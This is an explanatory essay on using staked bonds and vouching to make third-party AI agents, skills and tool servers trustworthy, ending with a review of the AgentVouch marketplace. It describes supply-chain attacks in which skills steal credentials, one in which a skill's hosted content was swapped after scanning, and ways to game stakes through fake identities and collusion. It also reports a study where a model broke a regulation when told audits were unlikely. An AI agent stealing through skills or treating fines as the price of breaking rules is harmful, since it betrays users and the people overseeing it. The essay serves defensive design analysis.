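# Can Staked Vouching Make Third-Party AI Agents and Tools Trustworthy?

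## Why unknown agents and tools are hard to trust, and what staked vouching proposes

In staked vouching, one party, the voucher, endorses another and puts up something of value that it loses if the endorsed party misbehaves. Lenders and building contractors have relied on versions of this idea for generations. In 2025 and 2026, researchers and developers began to apply it to AI agents, which had started to depend heavily on software from strangers.

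An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions for its user, such as editing files, querying databases, sending messages or spending money. A third-party agent is built or run by someone other than the user. People also extend their own agents with other people's work, mostly skills and tool servers. Below, "author" means the developer or operator of any of these.

### What a user lets in

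A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads to gain an ability, such as preparing invoices in a company's house style. It is an ordinary folder, and installing it means copying it to where the agent will look. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent then follows the text as instructions and runs the code with whatever files, network access and passwords the agent already has. The skill adds no new privileges but influences how the agent uses its existing ones.

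The skill format includes a field for listing tools. In at least one major agent, listing a tool there removes the confirmation prompt for that tool and doesn't block unlisted tools, so the field doesn't limit a skill the way a phone's permission list limits an app. Of the 6,061 skills whose headers Pandey and colleagues could read, only 770 listed anything in this field, and 59% of those understated what the package could do.

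A tool server is a program that offers functions to an agent, such as searching a calendar, through a shared protocol, usually the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) distinguishes local servers, which run on the user's machine under the user's identity, from remote servers, which run on someone else's machine and respond over the internet. A remote server cannot directly read the user's disk, but its operator receives everything the agent sends it and can change the program at any time. In both cases, the model treats the server's description of its tools as trusted text when deciding what to do.

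A user who gives a task to a third-party agent also gives it the data and access the task requires, and that agent may pass part of the job to another. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, recommends that each agent in such a chain pass on only the access its sub-task needs. It also points out that the party at the top has no contract with the agent at the bottom, and so depends on the agents in between to check the work.

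The possible harms are similar in all these cases. A bad component can steal credentials or private data, make the agent serve someone else's purposes, or leave behind something that does damage later.

### Why inspection does not settle the matter

A skill is mostly plain text, but even a careful user may not be able to tell from reading it whether it is safe, because honest and dishonest packages need the same abilities. Pandey and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a skill that reads a report, fetches an access token and uploads the report to an outside service. This could be what the user wants or theft, depending on who owns the destination. In their sample of 6,309 listings from two marketplaces, 397 could both reach credentials and send data out, and half could run commands on the user's computer. Only 5.4% received a verdict of malicious or suspicious.

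Even that 5.4% calls for caution. The verdicts are scores from a language model, the company that employs three of the five authors built the scanner, and about a third of the listings with any sign of threat were offensive security tools, which have legitimate uses. Studies that count only confirmed cases report far lower rates. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) scanned about 134,000 skills on three marketplaces, and its human reviewers confirmed 131 as malicious, roughly one in a thousand. Of these, 82 posed as something harmless. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) reports 157 confirmed cases from a snapshot of 98,380. These counts are lower bounds, since reviewers looked only at skills a detector had flagged. The true rate probably lies somewhere in the wide range between the two kinds of estimate.

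Professional scanners often disagree about which skills are suspicious. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of the skills, but all five agreed on only 33. The researchers then read 2,887 flagged cases from a wider set alongside the software projects they came from, and only 15 still looked suspicious. The real number may be higher, because a clever attacker could fake a respectable project. Still, on these figures, a system that took people's money whenever a scanner flagged a skill would take most of it from innocent people.

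Tool servers have a different problem, mostly carelessness. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned the code of 14,353 servers from the public MCP registry and found a serious weakness in 11.1%, or about 7.6% after correcting for false alarms with a hand-checked sample. Typically, the server accepted connections from anyone. The scan found no overt hidden instructions aimed at the model, though it could have missed disguised ones. Padilla tested 414 live servers and found that 91.8% did not use OAuth, a standard way of controlling access. None of this shows bad intent, so anyone who vouches for a server needs to know in advance whether a breach includes negligence or only malice.

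Popularity is a poor substitute for inspection. Kraishan found essentially no correlation between a server's stars (user bookmarks on the code-hosting site GitHub) and its number of weaknesses. In a model that held code size and age fixed, more stars were associated with somewhat lower risk, but popular servers also tend to be larger, and larger servers had more weaknesses. Attackers can also fake popularity, as a case below shows.

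Even if a reviewer did read everything and got it right, the product could change the next day. Among 8,900 servers with more than one published version, Kraishan found that 51.1% had changed what they advertised and 40.6% had done so without changing any identifier. About 370 had moved to a different host under the same name. Most of those moves were surely routine, as Kraishan says, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry also does not record versions of the tools themselves.

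In June 2026, a security firm called AIR demonstrated the same weakness in skills with a harmless test skill. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and, by the firm's own count, reached 26,000 agents. The skill pointed to material hosted elsewhere, which AIR swapped after the checks (Hoppe, 2026, *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*). TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* (August 2026) describes real attacks of this kind, in which criminals cloned existing skills and added credential-stealing code later; one family of malicious skills reached 1.7 million downloads.

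A skill can become unsafe without its author doing anything. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills that an outsider could have hijacked by taking over one of seven abandoned code repositories. In Pandey and colleagues' sample, 99% of the skills that declared a dependency on other software left at least one without a fixed version, so a change by another developer could alter what the skill does.

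This means anyone who vouches has to choose between vouching for one exact version and vouching for its author. A vouch for one version is fairly easy to judge afterwards, but it lapses with the next update. Vouching for the author also covers future versions, which is closer to what users need, but it exposes the voucher to risk from code that nobody has written yet.

Hidden quality also distorts the market. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) warns of adverse selection among agents. Safety checks take time and computing power, so an agent that skips them can undercut one that runs them. Buyers who cannot tell which agent runs the checks have little reason to pay more for it.

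### The basic arrangement

Staked vouching tries to replace the user's own inspection with somebody else's willingness to lose money. Reduced to essentials, it runs like this:

1. An author publishes an agent, a skill or a tool server.
2. A voucher endorses it and locks a stake, which is money that the voucher cannot withdraw for a set period and can lose after misconduct. The stake sits in escrow, either with a neutral holder or in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds funds and pays them out by fixed rules.
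3. A user sees the stake, treats it as evidence and relies on the product.
4. Something goes wrong, and the user or another observer alleges a breach.
5. An adjudicator, meaning whoever has the power to rule on the matter, decides whether a breach occurred.
6. If there was none, the voucher gets the stake back when the period ends. If there was one, the voucher loses some or all of it, a penalty that goes by the name of slashing.

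A voucher also needs an incentive, such as a fee or a share of the author's revenue, because it would otherwise take on risk for no return.

Tomašev and colleagues work out the later steps in some detail, for a case where the agent doing the work posts the stake itself. Under their scheme, the work counts as successful unless the client objects within a fixed dispute period. The client must post a matching bond to object, which presumably discourages frivolous claims. If automatic checks cannot resolve the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents rules on it, and the smart contract then releases or slashes the stake. An error that surfaces after the dispute period damages only the agent's reputation, which leaves a gap for software whose harm can take months to show.

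Locking the money beforehand matters because developers can vanish. Padilla found that 41.6% of the servers confirmed in one round of measurement had disappeared about three days later. A victim can still collect from an escrow account when the developer no longer exists under that name. The smart contract can move money reliably once it has a verdict, but it cannot determine whether a skill stole something. Somebody has to make that judgement and pay for the work it takes.

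### Four jobs for one stake

People who propose stakes often have different purposes in mind, and an arrangement can serve one of them well while failing at the rest.

Screening means telling good authors from bad ones before endorsing them. The hope is that vouchers with money at risk will look harder than those without, or will decline to back strangers. How quickly a voucher's record could show that they screen depends on how common bad products are. If one skill in a thousand is malicious, a voucher who picked a hundred at random would have about a 90% chance of backing no malicious ones. If 5.4% of skills are malicious, that chance falls to about 0.4%. So if the true rate is closer to one in a thousand, a long clean record is very weak evidence that a voucher checked anything.

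Monitoring means watching an author's conduct after the endorsement, and it may be the more valuable service because products change so often. A stake motivates a voucher to monitor only while the money is locked, and only if the voucher can do something useful about trouble, such as warning users or withdrawing the endorsement from future versions.

Deterrence depends on whether the author has a reason to behave. An author who posted the money obviously does. When a voucher posted it, the author's reason has to come from their relationship. The voucher may refuse to back the author again, demand repayment, or enforce the author's obligations by pressing and helping the author to keep them. If the two have no continuing relationship, it is hard to see why the author would care whether the voucher loses money.

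Compensation means paying the victims, so it depends on where the slashed money goes. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes that a forfeited bond go either to an insurance pool or to the harmed party. Both options punish whoever forfeits the bond equally, but only direct payment guarantees the victim anything. The stake may also be too small. A few hundred dollars might persuade a voucher to read a skill's code carefully and still cover almost none of the loss when the skill empties a user's account.

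### Whose money, and whose judgement

An author bond is a stake that authors post on their own conduct. *Distributional AGI Safety* and *Intelligent AI Delegation* both describe bonds of this type. Authors know their own intentions best, so a bond can reveal something about those intentions, but it adds no independent judgement and favours authors with spare cash. A third party's stake best fits the term "staked vouching" because it adds the judgement of someone independent who loses the stake if wrong.

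In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving agents verifiable credentials, which are digitally signed statements that work like a licence or a certificate. They imagine an agent's reputation as a portfolio of these credentials. A well-regarded endorser who signs one without staking money still risks their reputation, but no one can use that reputation to compensate a victim, and an unknown endorser has nothing to lose by signing.

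That last point matters because new identities are so easy to create. One party can run many accounts that pose as independent participants, known as Sybil identities. For example, a developer might publish a skill from one account and praise it from four others. Something like this happened on a large scale in early 2026 on ClawHub, a skill marketplace where publishing required only one file and an account more than a week old. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that investigators traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve publisher accounts, 677 of them to a single account, and that the attackers inflated download counts and ratings to rank above legitimate alternatives. Cryptocurrency payment accounts offer no natural check either, since people can open them without registration or identification, which *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists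 as a characteristic feature of cryptocurrency. Public records also help less when their subjects can start again under new identities, as *Tempting the Agent* (2026) argues about ERC-8004, a set of open registries for agent identities and ratings.

Stakes make Sybil identities more expensive, because each false voucher has to lock real money, but these identities can still be useful to an author. An author who secretly vouches for its own skill through a second account has in effect posted an author bond. The money is still at risk, but users do not get the independent judgement they think they are getting.

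A related problem is collusion, in which separate parties secretly work together against the people who rely on them. Suppose a voucher stakes $500 on a skill that its author designed to steal. The author expects to take $5,000 and promises the voucher $1,000 of it. Even if the adjudicator slashes the full stake, the voucher comes out $500 ahead. If accusers receive the slashed money, an accuser can also collude with a corrupt adjudicator to split the stake of a voucher who did nothing wrong.

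Proposals for AI agents are too new to have much of a record on these questions, but three older institutions have long ones. In joint-liability microfinance, each borrower in a group is liable for the others' loans, so researchers can study whether people who know one another screen, monitor and enforce when their own money depends on it. A surety bond is a paid guarantee, usually from a specialist firm, that a contractor will meet its obligations. It shows how vouching works as a profession, with prices, investigations and disputed claims. In the web of trust around PGP, an encryption program from 1991, users signed one another's cryptographic keys to confirm who owned them. They staked no money, so the web of trust shows how well endorsement works without a financial stake.

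## How large a stake must be to change behavior

An author considering stealing from users can compare the gain from the theft with its probable cost. Economists have long modelled deterrence this way, and the comparison gives a minimum size for a stake.

### The author's calculation

Let G be the gain from misconduct. If someone proves the breach, the author loses the bond, B, and the value of its reputation, V, meaning the future income its good name would have earned. Many breaches never come to light, so let p be the chance that somebody proves this one while the bond is still locked. Misconduct doesn't pay when

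p × (B + V) ≥ G

Suppose a skill for paying invoices would let its author steal $50,000. The author has posted a $5,000 bond, has a reputation worth $10,000, and has a 50% chance of being caught and losing both. The expected loss is 0.5 × $15,000, or $7,500, so a purely selfish author steals and expects to gain $42,500. If the chance of being caught stayed the same, the bond would have to be at least $90,000 to deter the theft.

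This assumes that the thief keeps the money. Cochinescu (2026) works out both this case and the one where exposure also reverses the gain, in *ECO/CPO-DAG*, a design for penalising contradictory records in supply chains. If the gain is reversed, the total at risk in the invoice example has to exceed $50,000 instead of $100,000. Cochinescu recommends planning for the harsher case, because a fraud is often complete before anyone can prove it. The harsher case also applies to stolen passwords and cryptocurrency payments.

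The chance of proof matters as much as the size of the bond, and it is easy to overestimate because someone has to notice the breach, report it and convince the adjudicator. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, simulated a town of ten AI agents in which an offender gained 80 points from an act of intimidation and lost 210 if a report of it was proven. Agents reported only about a third of crimes, so the expected penalty was about 69 points when a signed record supplied the proof and about 34 when proof depended on witnesses, both less than the 80 points gained.

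*AgentCity* (2026), a design for governing economies of agents, uses different chances of detection for different levels of checking. Its pessimistic figure for one level is 0.33, and its figure for some attacks under stronger checking is more than 0.90. Both are assumptions rather than measured rates. Deterring a $50,000 theft takes about $56,000 in bond and reputation if the chance of detection is 0.90, and about $152,000 if it is 0.33.

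Smart contracts help with one part of the problem, which is that a marketplace might hesitate to punish a popular author who brings in fees. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (2026) points out that a contract slashes the stake automatically once the outcome is recorded, so punishment doesn't depend on anyone finding it worthwhile.

The gain from cheating can grow long after the author posts the bond. AIR reported that its test skill spread to 26,000 agents. At that scale, an author who took just $2 from each agent's user would collect $52,000. So either the bond needs to rise with use, or something else needs to limit what the author can take. Limits may be cheaper. If spending caps kept the invoice author from stealing $7,500 or more, the existing $5,000 bond would be enough.

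### Why other people's money doesn't deter the author

The author's condition does not include the stakes of independent vouchers. If ten strangers each stake $10,000 on the invoice skill, the $100,000 total may reassure a user. But the author still has only $15,000 to lose, because the $100,000 belongs to the strangers.

Vouchers can change the outcome only if they act. Good screening may keep a dishonest author from getting any endorsement, monitoring raises p, and enforcement raises the author's potential loss. If a contract let the ten vouchers recover their whole $100,000 from the author, the author's expected loss would rise to $57,500. That would deter the theft, provided the author had the money and the vouchers could find it.

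When vouchers secretly work with the author, their stakes help deter the group, since the group would lose them. But the stakes may be too small. If the vouchers have put up $20,000, the group has $35,000 at risk and an expected loss of $17,500, which leaves an expected profit of $32,500 to share.

Cochinescu shows that collusion can raise or lower the required stake. If several parties split one gain, each wins less but still risks a full stake, so they are easier to deter. But colluders can also cover for one another. Suppose the vouchers were the people most likely to notice the theft, and their silence cuts p from 0.5 to 0.2. The group's expected loss is then $7,000, less than the author faced alone before the vouchers added their $20,000.

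### When a voucher has reason to check

Suppose a voucher stakes $1,000 on an author who has a 4% chance of misconduct in a given year, and p is still 0.5. Slashing will cost the voucher an average of $20 a year (0.04 × 0.5 × $1,000). Locking up the money costs another $50 a year if the voucher could have earned 5% elsewhere. The voucher therefore needs at least $70 a year to break even.

Now let the voucher buy a $200 code review that would halve the risk of misconduct. The review cuts the expected slashing from $20 to $10, so the voucher would be spending $200 to save $10. Checking pays only when

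stake × reduction in risk × p ≥ cost of the check

With these numbers, the stake has to reach $20,000 before the review is worth buying. Below that, vouchers who skip the review can undercut those who buy it. On a $1,000 stake, a voucher who buys the review must charge $260 a year to break even, while one who skips it can offer an endorsement that looks the same for $70.

The required stake rises as misconduct gets rarer. If only one skill in a thousand is malicious, the same review isn't worth buying until the stake reaches $800,000. Cheaper checks would lower the required stake. If the risk were 4%, an automated review that cost $2 and worked equally well would be worth buying at a stake of $200. But scanners often give conflicting results for the same skill, so it's doubtful that a $2 scan would remove half the risk.

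Blockchain researchers call this problem the verifier's dilemma. *It Takes Two* (2024) describes how people paid to check work become lazy when the rewards are too small, especially when nearly everything they check is valid. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) proves that if checkers can report only "success" or "fail", and checking takes any effort, no system of rewards can create a stable arrangement in which everyone works honestly and the checkers always check. When nobody cheats, a checker does best to approve everything without looking, which makes it safe to cheat.

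One remedy is for the marketplace to plant decoys, which are skills it knows are bad. If it made one in ten of the skills offered to vouchers a decoy, and always slashed the stake of anyone who backed one, the $200 review would pay for itself at a stake of about $3,400 instead of $20,000. Vouchers would charge more, since even careful ones would sometimes back a decoy. The marketplace would also have to keep the decoys away from users.

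A voucher that discovers a theft after its endorsement has a financial reason not to report it. Reporting turns an even chance of losing $1,000 into a near certainty, which raises the voucher's expected loss by about $500. Designers who want vouchers to report problems probably need to let the first one to do so keep most of its stake.

### When many vouchers share the job

Spreading the stake over many people weakens the incentive further. Suppose ten vouchers each stake $5,000 on the author with the 4% risk. Buying the $200 review would save them $500 as a group, but each would save only $50 and would rather somebody else paid. Cochinescu expects the same free riding among observers who watch for contradictory records. Watching takes effort and only the first to report a contradiction collects a reward, so observers will tend to watch too little. The ten vouchers could avoid this problem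 by agreeing in advance to split the cost of the review, or by appointing a lead voucher with a stake large enough to make checking worthwhile.

Extra vouchers also add little if they all check in the same way. If ten vouchers each have an independent 20% chance of spotting a theft, the chance that at least one spots it is 89%. If all ten run the same scanner on the same files, they either all spot it or all miss it, so the chance stays at 20%. They would also lose their stakes together, which matters to anyone relying on those stakes for compensation.

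### How a good reputation can raise the temptation

The invoice example gave reputation a fixed value of $10,000. In practice, a good reputation brings in future income that an author would lose by cheating, but it also brings in more customers to cheat. *Tempting the Agent* models both effects.

In the model, clients entrust more business to an agent as its rating and track record improve. Each period, the agent either works honestly or cheats. Honest work earns a fee on every dollar of business. The agent also chooses how much effort to put into quality, and more effort improves its later ratings. If it cheats, it takes a larger share of that business once, then forfeits any stake, pays to re-enter the market and, in the main version of the model, starts again with almost no reputation.

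When reputations change slowly and there is no stake, a better reputation makes cheating more tempting if

θ × (1 − β) > f

Here θ is the share of the business that the agent can steal, f is the fee, and β is how much the agent values a dollar next period compared with a dollar now. Dividing both sides by 1 − β shows that the condition holds when the agent can steal more per dollar of business than it would earn by collecting the fee forever.

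In the paper's baseline, an agent can steal 70 cents per dollar of business (θ = 0.7) and earns a fee of 6 cents (f = 0.06). If the discount factor β is 0.9, all future fees are worth 60 cents per dollar of business, which is less than the agent can steal, so the temptation to steal grows as the agent gets more business. If β is 0.95, the fees are worth $1.20, and the agent gains more by keeping its good reputation than by stealing.

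The condition shows only whether the temptation to cheat rises or falls. Whether cheating is profitable also depends on the cost of starting over. With the baseline re-entry cost and β at 0.9, the paper's formula implies that an agent does best to behave honestly until its business reaches about 45% of the most it can attract. Above that level, it does best to exploit its reputation by cheating, and a user who looked at its record would see only honest work.

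A stake that grows with the agent's business can remove the tipping point. With a 3% cost of capital, the same formula implies that a stake of about 8% of current business is enough, because the threat of losing a good reputation provides most of the deterrence. An agent that cared only about the present period would need a stake of about 61%. Both figures assume that an agent that cheats always loses its stake and its reputation. If only half of breaches were detected, the agent would need to stake at least twice as much.

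Even agents that never cheat pay the cost of locked capital every period. If that cost per dollar is greater than 1 − β, a larger stake can make cheating more tempting for an agent with a lot of business. When reputations change very slowly, the added temptation is never enough to make an honest agent cheat. That result assumes that fees always exceed the cost of the stake, and the paper leaves stakes too large to meet this condition to future work. It also finds that honest agents never put more effort into quality as the stake rises, and may put in less, because each dollar of business earns them less. It therefore recommends the smallest stake that still prevents cheating.

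The paper's computer solutions broadly agree with the algebra. Larger stakes and more patient agents generally shrank the range of reputations at which cheating was profitable. In one set of runs where reputations changed slowly, raising the stake from zero to 30% of business eventually eliminated that range. The simple formula was less accurate when reputations changed faster. These results show how the incentives interact, but the parameters are illustrative, and the model has not yet been tested against data from real agent markets.

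### Cheap new identities

The computer solutions also showed that cheating was generally profitable in fewer situations when a cheat had to start again under a new identity than when it could carry on with a damaged rating. This is because newcomers in the model get almost no business. Easy new identities are still a problem where people treat newcomers well, because starting again is then no punishment.

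*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models the harm done by treating newcomers badly. People meet in random pairs, and each person can cooperate or cheat. If everyone has to keep the same name, people can punish a cheat at the next meeting, and nearly full cooperation can last. If new names are free, a cheat can return under a new name and be indistinguishable from a newcomer. Cooperation can still survive if newcomers accept poor treatment from established members at first, but honest newcomers then suffer along with the returning cheats.

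Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does substantially better in a large group whose members sometimes make mistakes. The group loses about 5% of the benefits of full cooperation if newcomers replace a tenth of its members each period, and about 11% if they replace a fifth.

Charging for new identities would avoid these dues, but a fee high enough to deter wealthy cheats may shut out honest people with little money. Friedman and Resnick show that even the best fee can exclude some of the poor and still fail to deter some of the rich. They note that a refundable bond has a further drawback, because some central authority must decide who forfeits it.

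"The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" favors a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. A trusted intermediary issues each person one identifier per community, using cryptography that prevents the intermediary from learning which identifier belongs to whom. For AI agents, the identifier would have to belong to the person or company in charge of them, since one developer can run thousands of agents.

Vouching could give honest newcomers another way to enter the market. A developer with no savings or track record might avoid the dues newcomers face by persuading a former colleague to stake money on them. But this developer has little reputation to lose, so the colleague would be relying mainly on their relationship.

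### Whether the loss reaches someone who can respond

These calculations assume that whoever bears the loss controls the agent and will act differently to avoid it. In the town that Hyland-Wood and colleagues simulated, the agents themselves bore the penalties. One agent, instructed to create conflict, committed 86% of the crimes in their third study and received 54 of the 57 penalties. The median time between a penalty and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time.

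The other nine agents committed fewer crimes when a signed record backed up reports, 11 compared with 28. That might be because the proof was more reliable or because their instructions told them it was certain. Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested only one model family, Grok, and had helped design the record-keeping technology. Still, it isn't surprising that a fine failed to stop an agent whose instructions stayed the same. Its operator could have changed those instructions, so a stake is more likely to work if the operator loses it.

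Agents that do take penalties into account can break a rule more often when a penalty is added. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models choose a supplier for a company. A regulation required a certified supplier, and the cheapest certified supplier cost $2,400 more than the cheapest alternative. Gemini 3 Flash always obeyed when the prompt mentioned no penalty. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it obeyed only 34% of the time. With a likely audit and a $7,200 fine, it always obeyed again. Two other models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash, obeyed every time with or without the small fine.

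Each of these percentages comes from at most 25 trials, but a fall from 100% to 34% is far too large to be due to chance. An agent that knows about a small bond might similarly treat it as the price of breaking a rule. For models that react this way, Okamoto and colleagues recommend leaving the size of the penalty out of the instructions.

A stake also doesn't deter someone who doesn't own it. An outsider who hijacked one of the skills that Holzbauer and colleagues found exposed would lose neither the author's bond nor the author's reputation, so B and V would both be zero. Cochinescu points out that a thief who steals a signing key can even get the honest owner's stake slashed. The stake at least gives the owner a reason to guard the key.

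### Honest mistakes

On September 10, 2025, the Ethereum blockchain slashed 39 validators, participants that stake cryptocurrency and vote on new entries. SSV Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2025) traces the incident to a maintenance error in which the operator, Ankr, accidentally ran a second copy of the validators, so the same keys were signing in two places. Ethereum penalises conflicting signatures whatever their cause.

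A stake can make precautions against accidents worth buying, though it can't deter the accidents themselves. Suppose the invoice author, with $15,000 in bond and reputation at stake, has a 4% chance each year of shipping a harmful bug. If p is 0.5, a precaution that halves this risk saves the author $150 a year on average. The author would pay for a $100 test but not for a $2,000 security audit, even if the audit would save users far more than it cost.

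If mistakes were excused, thieves would claim to have made one, so Friedman and Resnick accept that their model has to punish people who slip up. But punishing innocent people also weakens deterrence. If the adjudicator wrongly slashes 10% of honest authors, stealing raises an author's chance of punishment by only 40 percentage points, from 10% to 50%. In the invoice example, the extra expected loss from stealing falls from $7,500 to $6,000, and an honest author can expect to lose $1,500.

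Larger bonds cost honest authors more. The $90,000 bond that would deter the $50,000 theft costs $4,500 a year at a 5% cost of capital. A 1% yearly chance of losing it through a mistake adds an expected $900. Anyone who expects to earn less than $5,400 a year from the skill would be better off not publishing it.

Penalizing carelessness less than theft would ease this burden, as long as the adjudicator can tell the two apart. Compensation doesn't require this distinction, because a user who has lost money needs it back whether or not the author meant harm.

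## AgentVouch: a skill marketplace where backers stake money on authors

AgentVouch is a marketplace for skills where people can stake money on an author and earn a share of the author's sales. Its makers write in *The Skills Supply Chain Attack Nobody Is Talking About* that they entered it in a hackathon in February 2026. It runs on devnet, a test network for the Solana blockchain whose free tokens have no market value, so its rules have not yet been tested with real money at stake.

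### From registration to payout

An author registers a blockchain profile tied to a cryptocurrency wallet and can then post an author bond in USDC, a cryptocurrency designed to stay worth one dollar. A free skill needs a minimum bond if the author lists it on the blockchain, but not if it exists only on AgentVouch's website. An author can sell a skill without a bond or vouchers.

Backers stake USDC on an author, not on a particular skill. AgentVouch's blog post *Junk Skills* describes a narrower kind of vouch, tied to one version of a skill. The June 2026 documentation includes only the author-wide kind.

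When someone buys a skill, 60% of the price goes to the author and 40% to the author's vouchers, in proportion to their stakes. If nobody else has staked on the author, the author keeps everything. AgentVouch takes no fee. The author's share passes through a holding account, but the default holding period is zero, so the author can withdraw it immediately.

Under this split, the vouchers receive 40% of an author's sales whether they have staked $1 or $100,000 between them. None of the program's core instructions lets an author accept or refuse a voucher, so a stranger who stakes $1 on an author with no other backers would apparently collect the full 40%. The author can get that money back by vouching through a second wallet. AgentVouch doesn't count an author's own bond as a vouch, but a second wallet looks like anyone else's. The author then keeps most or all of the price, and the skill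 appears to have an outside endorsement.

### When a skill goes wrong

Anyone who thinks an author has misbehaved can open a dispute about a skill, and proof of purchase is optional. When a dispute opens, the program records who is backing the author, and only those backers can lose money. This gives a backer who notices the problem early a reason to withdraw before anyone files a dispute. The documentation permits withdrawals "when allowed" and gives no notice period.

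If the adjudicator upholds the dispute, AgentVouch slashes the author's bond first. If the bond isn't enough and the skill is paid, it then slashes the vouchers' stakes. For a free skill, slashing stops at the author's bond, so vouchers have nothing to lose. AgentVouch still includes their money in the "total stake at risk" that it displays for the author, although its documentation warns that this total isn't available in every dispute. An author could attract vouchers with a good paid skill and then publish a free one that steals passwords, and the vouchers would keep their stakes.

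Buyers of a paid skill may be able to claim a refund of up to the price they paid. Someone who paid $5 for a skill that emptied a $5,000 account would get back at most $5.

The makers refer to an "authorized resolver" but don't identify one, and their documentation sets no slash rate and no deposit for opening a dispute. Vouchers can't estimate their expected losses without this information. AgentVouch's *Should You Let Your Agent Install That Skill?* acknowledges that adjudication, governance and fair disputes are open questions, and says backing should be slashable "in the long run".

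Recruiting adjudicators is difficult for any new system of this kind. A participant in the online discussion of *ERC-8210*, a draft standard for guaranteeing agents' work, said that nobody will lock up collateral without credible adjudicators, and that adjudicators won't join until there are enough guarantees to earn them fees.

The adjudicator also needs a definition of a breach. *Junk Skills* gives the example of a browser skill on ClawHub that installed without trouble but relied on a program that didn't exist. The makers would treat this as grounds for slashing, along with any behavior "materially different from the description". That wording leaves a lot to the adjudicator's judgement.

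SkillBond, a similar project on another test network, defines a breach much more narrowly. Authors declare what their skill may read, write and contact, and a committee slashes the stake only if the skill is shown to have violated that declaration or its code matches a known malicious pattern. Poor results and made-up answers don't count as breaches. This protects honest authors from disputes about quality, but someone still has to catch violations, because SkillBond doesn't control what a skill does when it runs.

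### The public record and what was running in mid-2026

Other people's software can query AgentVouch's records before installing a skill. The response includes the author's bond, vouches and disputes, a recommendation to allow, review or avoid the skill, and a reputation score. Under the default settings, each dollar at risk adds 10 points to the score and each upheld dispute subtracts 1,000, so an author can offset the lost points by adding $100 of stake. Still, the makers advise users to treat any upheld dispute as a strong warning.

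They also describe an author as "well-established" at scores above 100 million, but the formula can't produce a score much above 10 million. The threshold may be left over from AgentVouch's earlier formula, which gave a point for each billionth of a SOL, Solana's own currency.

In April 2026, AgentVouch's project page still listed author bonds among the things to build. By June, the makers had added bonds and switched stakes from SOL to USDC. The June version of AgentVouch's page lists registration, vouching, purchases and disputes as working on devnet. It lists several features as not yet built:

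- transitive trust, which would take into account who backs an author's backers
- a formal threshold for calling an author "trusted" or "verified"
- code signing and stronger guarantees that a skill's content hasn't changed
- the governance and refund reserves needed for a network with real money

AgentVouch doesn't guarantee a skill's content, which could make disputes harder to settle. A listing on the blockchain stores a link to the skill's text on AgentVouch's website, where the author can post new versions. AgentVouch calculates a fingerprint of the files and tries to save a copy on a separate storage network, but it publishes the skill even if the copy fails to save. Neither the project page nor the documentation gives figures for users, money staked or disputes decided.

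### Vouchers earn more from popular skills

AgentVouch pays vouchers based on sales, whether or not they verify anything, although its makers claim that vouchers "earn passive income from skills they verify".

Suppose an author with one voucher sells a $5 skill 1,000 times in a year. The author receives $3,000 and the voucher receives $2,000. Suppose also that the voucher has staked $10,000 and the author has a 4% chance of misconduct that year. If there is a 50% chance that somebody proves the misconduct, and the voucher then loses the whole stake, the expected loss is $200. Locking up the $10,000 costs another $500 at 5% interest. The voucher still expects to make $1,300, and would break even on an author with a 30% chance of misconduct.

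This voucher has little reason to check the skill. By the test in the previous section, a $200 code review that halved the risk would save only $100. The same $200 spent on advertising would pay for itself after 100 extra sales, because the voucher earns $2 on each sale.

With many vouchers, the total stake itself becomes misleading. Each new voucher dilutes the others' shares, so people would keep adding money until the expected return only just covered the cost. Compare two authors who each sell a $5 skill:

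| | Popular author | Careful author |
|---|---|---|
| Sales per year | 1,000 | 200 |
| Chance of misconduct | 10% | 0.1% |
| Vouchers' yearly income | $2,000 | $400 |
| Yearly cost per dollar staked | 10 cents | about 5 cents |
| Total stake at break-even | $20,000 | about $7,900 |

Each dollar staked costs a backer 5 cents for capital plus the expected loss from slashing, again assuming a 50% chance that cheating is proved. A user who compared the total stakes would see two and a half times as much money behind the author who is a hundred times more likely to cheat.

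A share of sales gives backers a reason to prefer authors who will still be selling in a few years, but also a reason to keep quiet about a problem that would end those sales. A negotiated fee per dollar staked would probably work better, since a risky author would have to pay more for the same backing.

Like AgentVouch, Percival Labs links backers' rewards to activity. It is building a staking system for AI agents and claims that people who back an agent earn 8–20% a year from fees on that agent's activity.

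### Who should get the slashed money

AgentVouch's makers claim that people can earn money by challenging bad authors, but they don't specify a share. SkillBond's published design gives 80% of a slashed stake to the whistleblower and 20% to an insurance fund. The whistleblower must first put up a deposit worth half the target's stake, and loses money if the committee rejects the report.

A reward this large lets a dishonest author recover most of the bond. Suppose an author with a $10,000 bond has finished stealing and expects to be caught. The author can report the skill through an accomplice, who posts the $5,000 deposit, proves the breach, and receives the deposit back plus an $8,000 reward. Together they lose only $2,000. The author would have to post a $50,000 bond to risk losing $10,000. SkillBond requires the people who verify breaches to have distinct identities and stakes of their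 own, but honest verifiers would still approve the report because it is accurate.

Sponsors could make self-reporting profitable. SkillBond lets third parties add money to an author's stake and share in any slashing. If an author puts up $25, sponsors add $9,975, and the 80% reward applies to the full $10,000, the author could arrange a report against themselves, lose $25 and collect $8,000, nearly all of it from sponsors.

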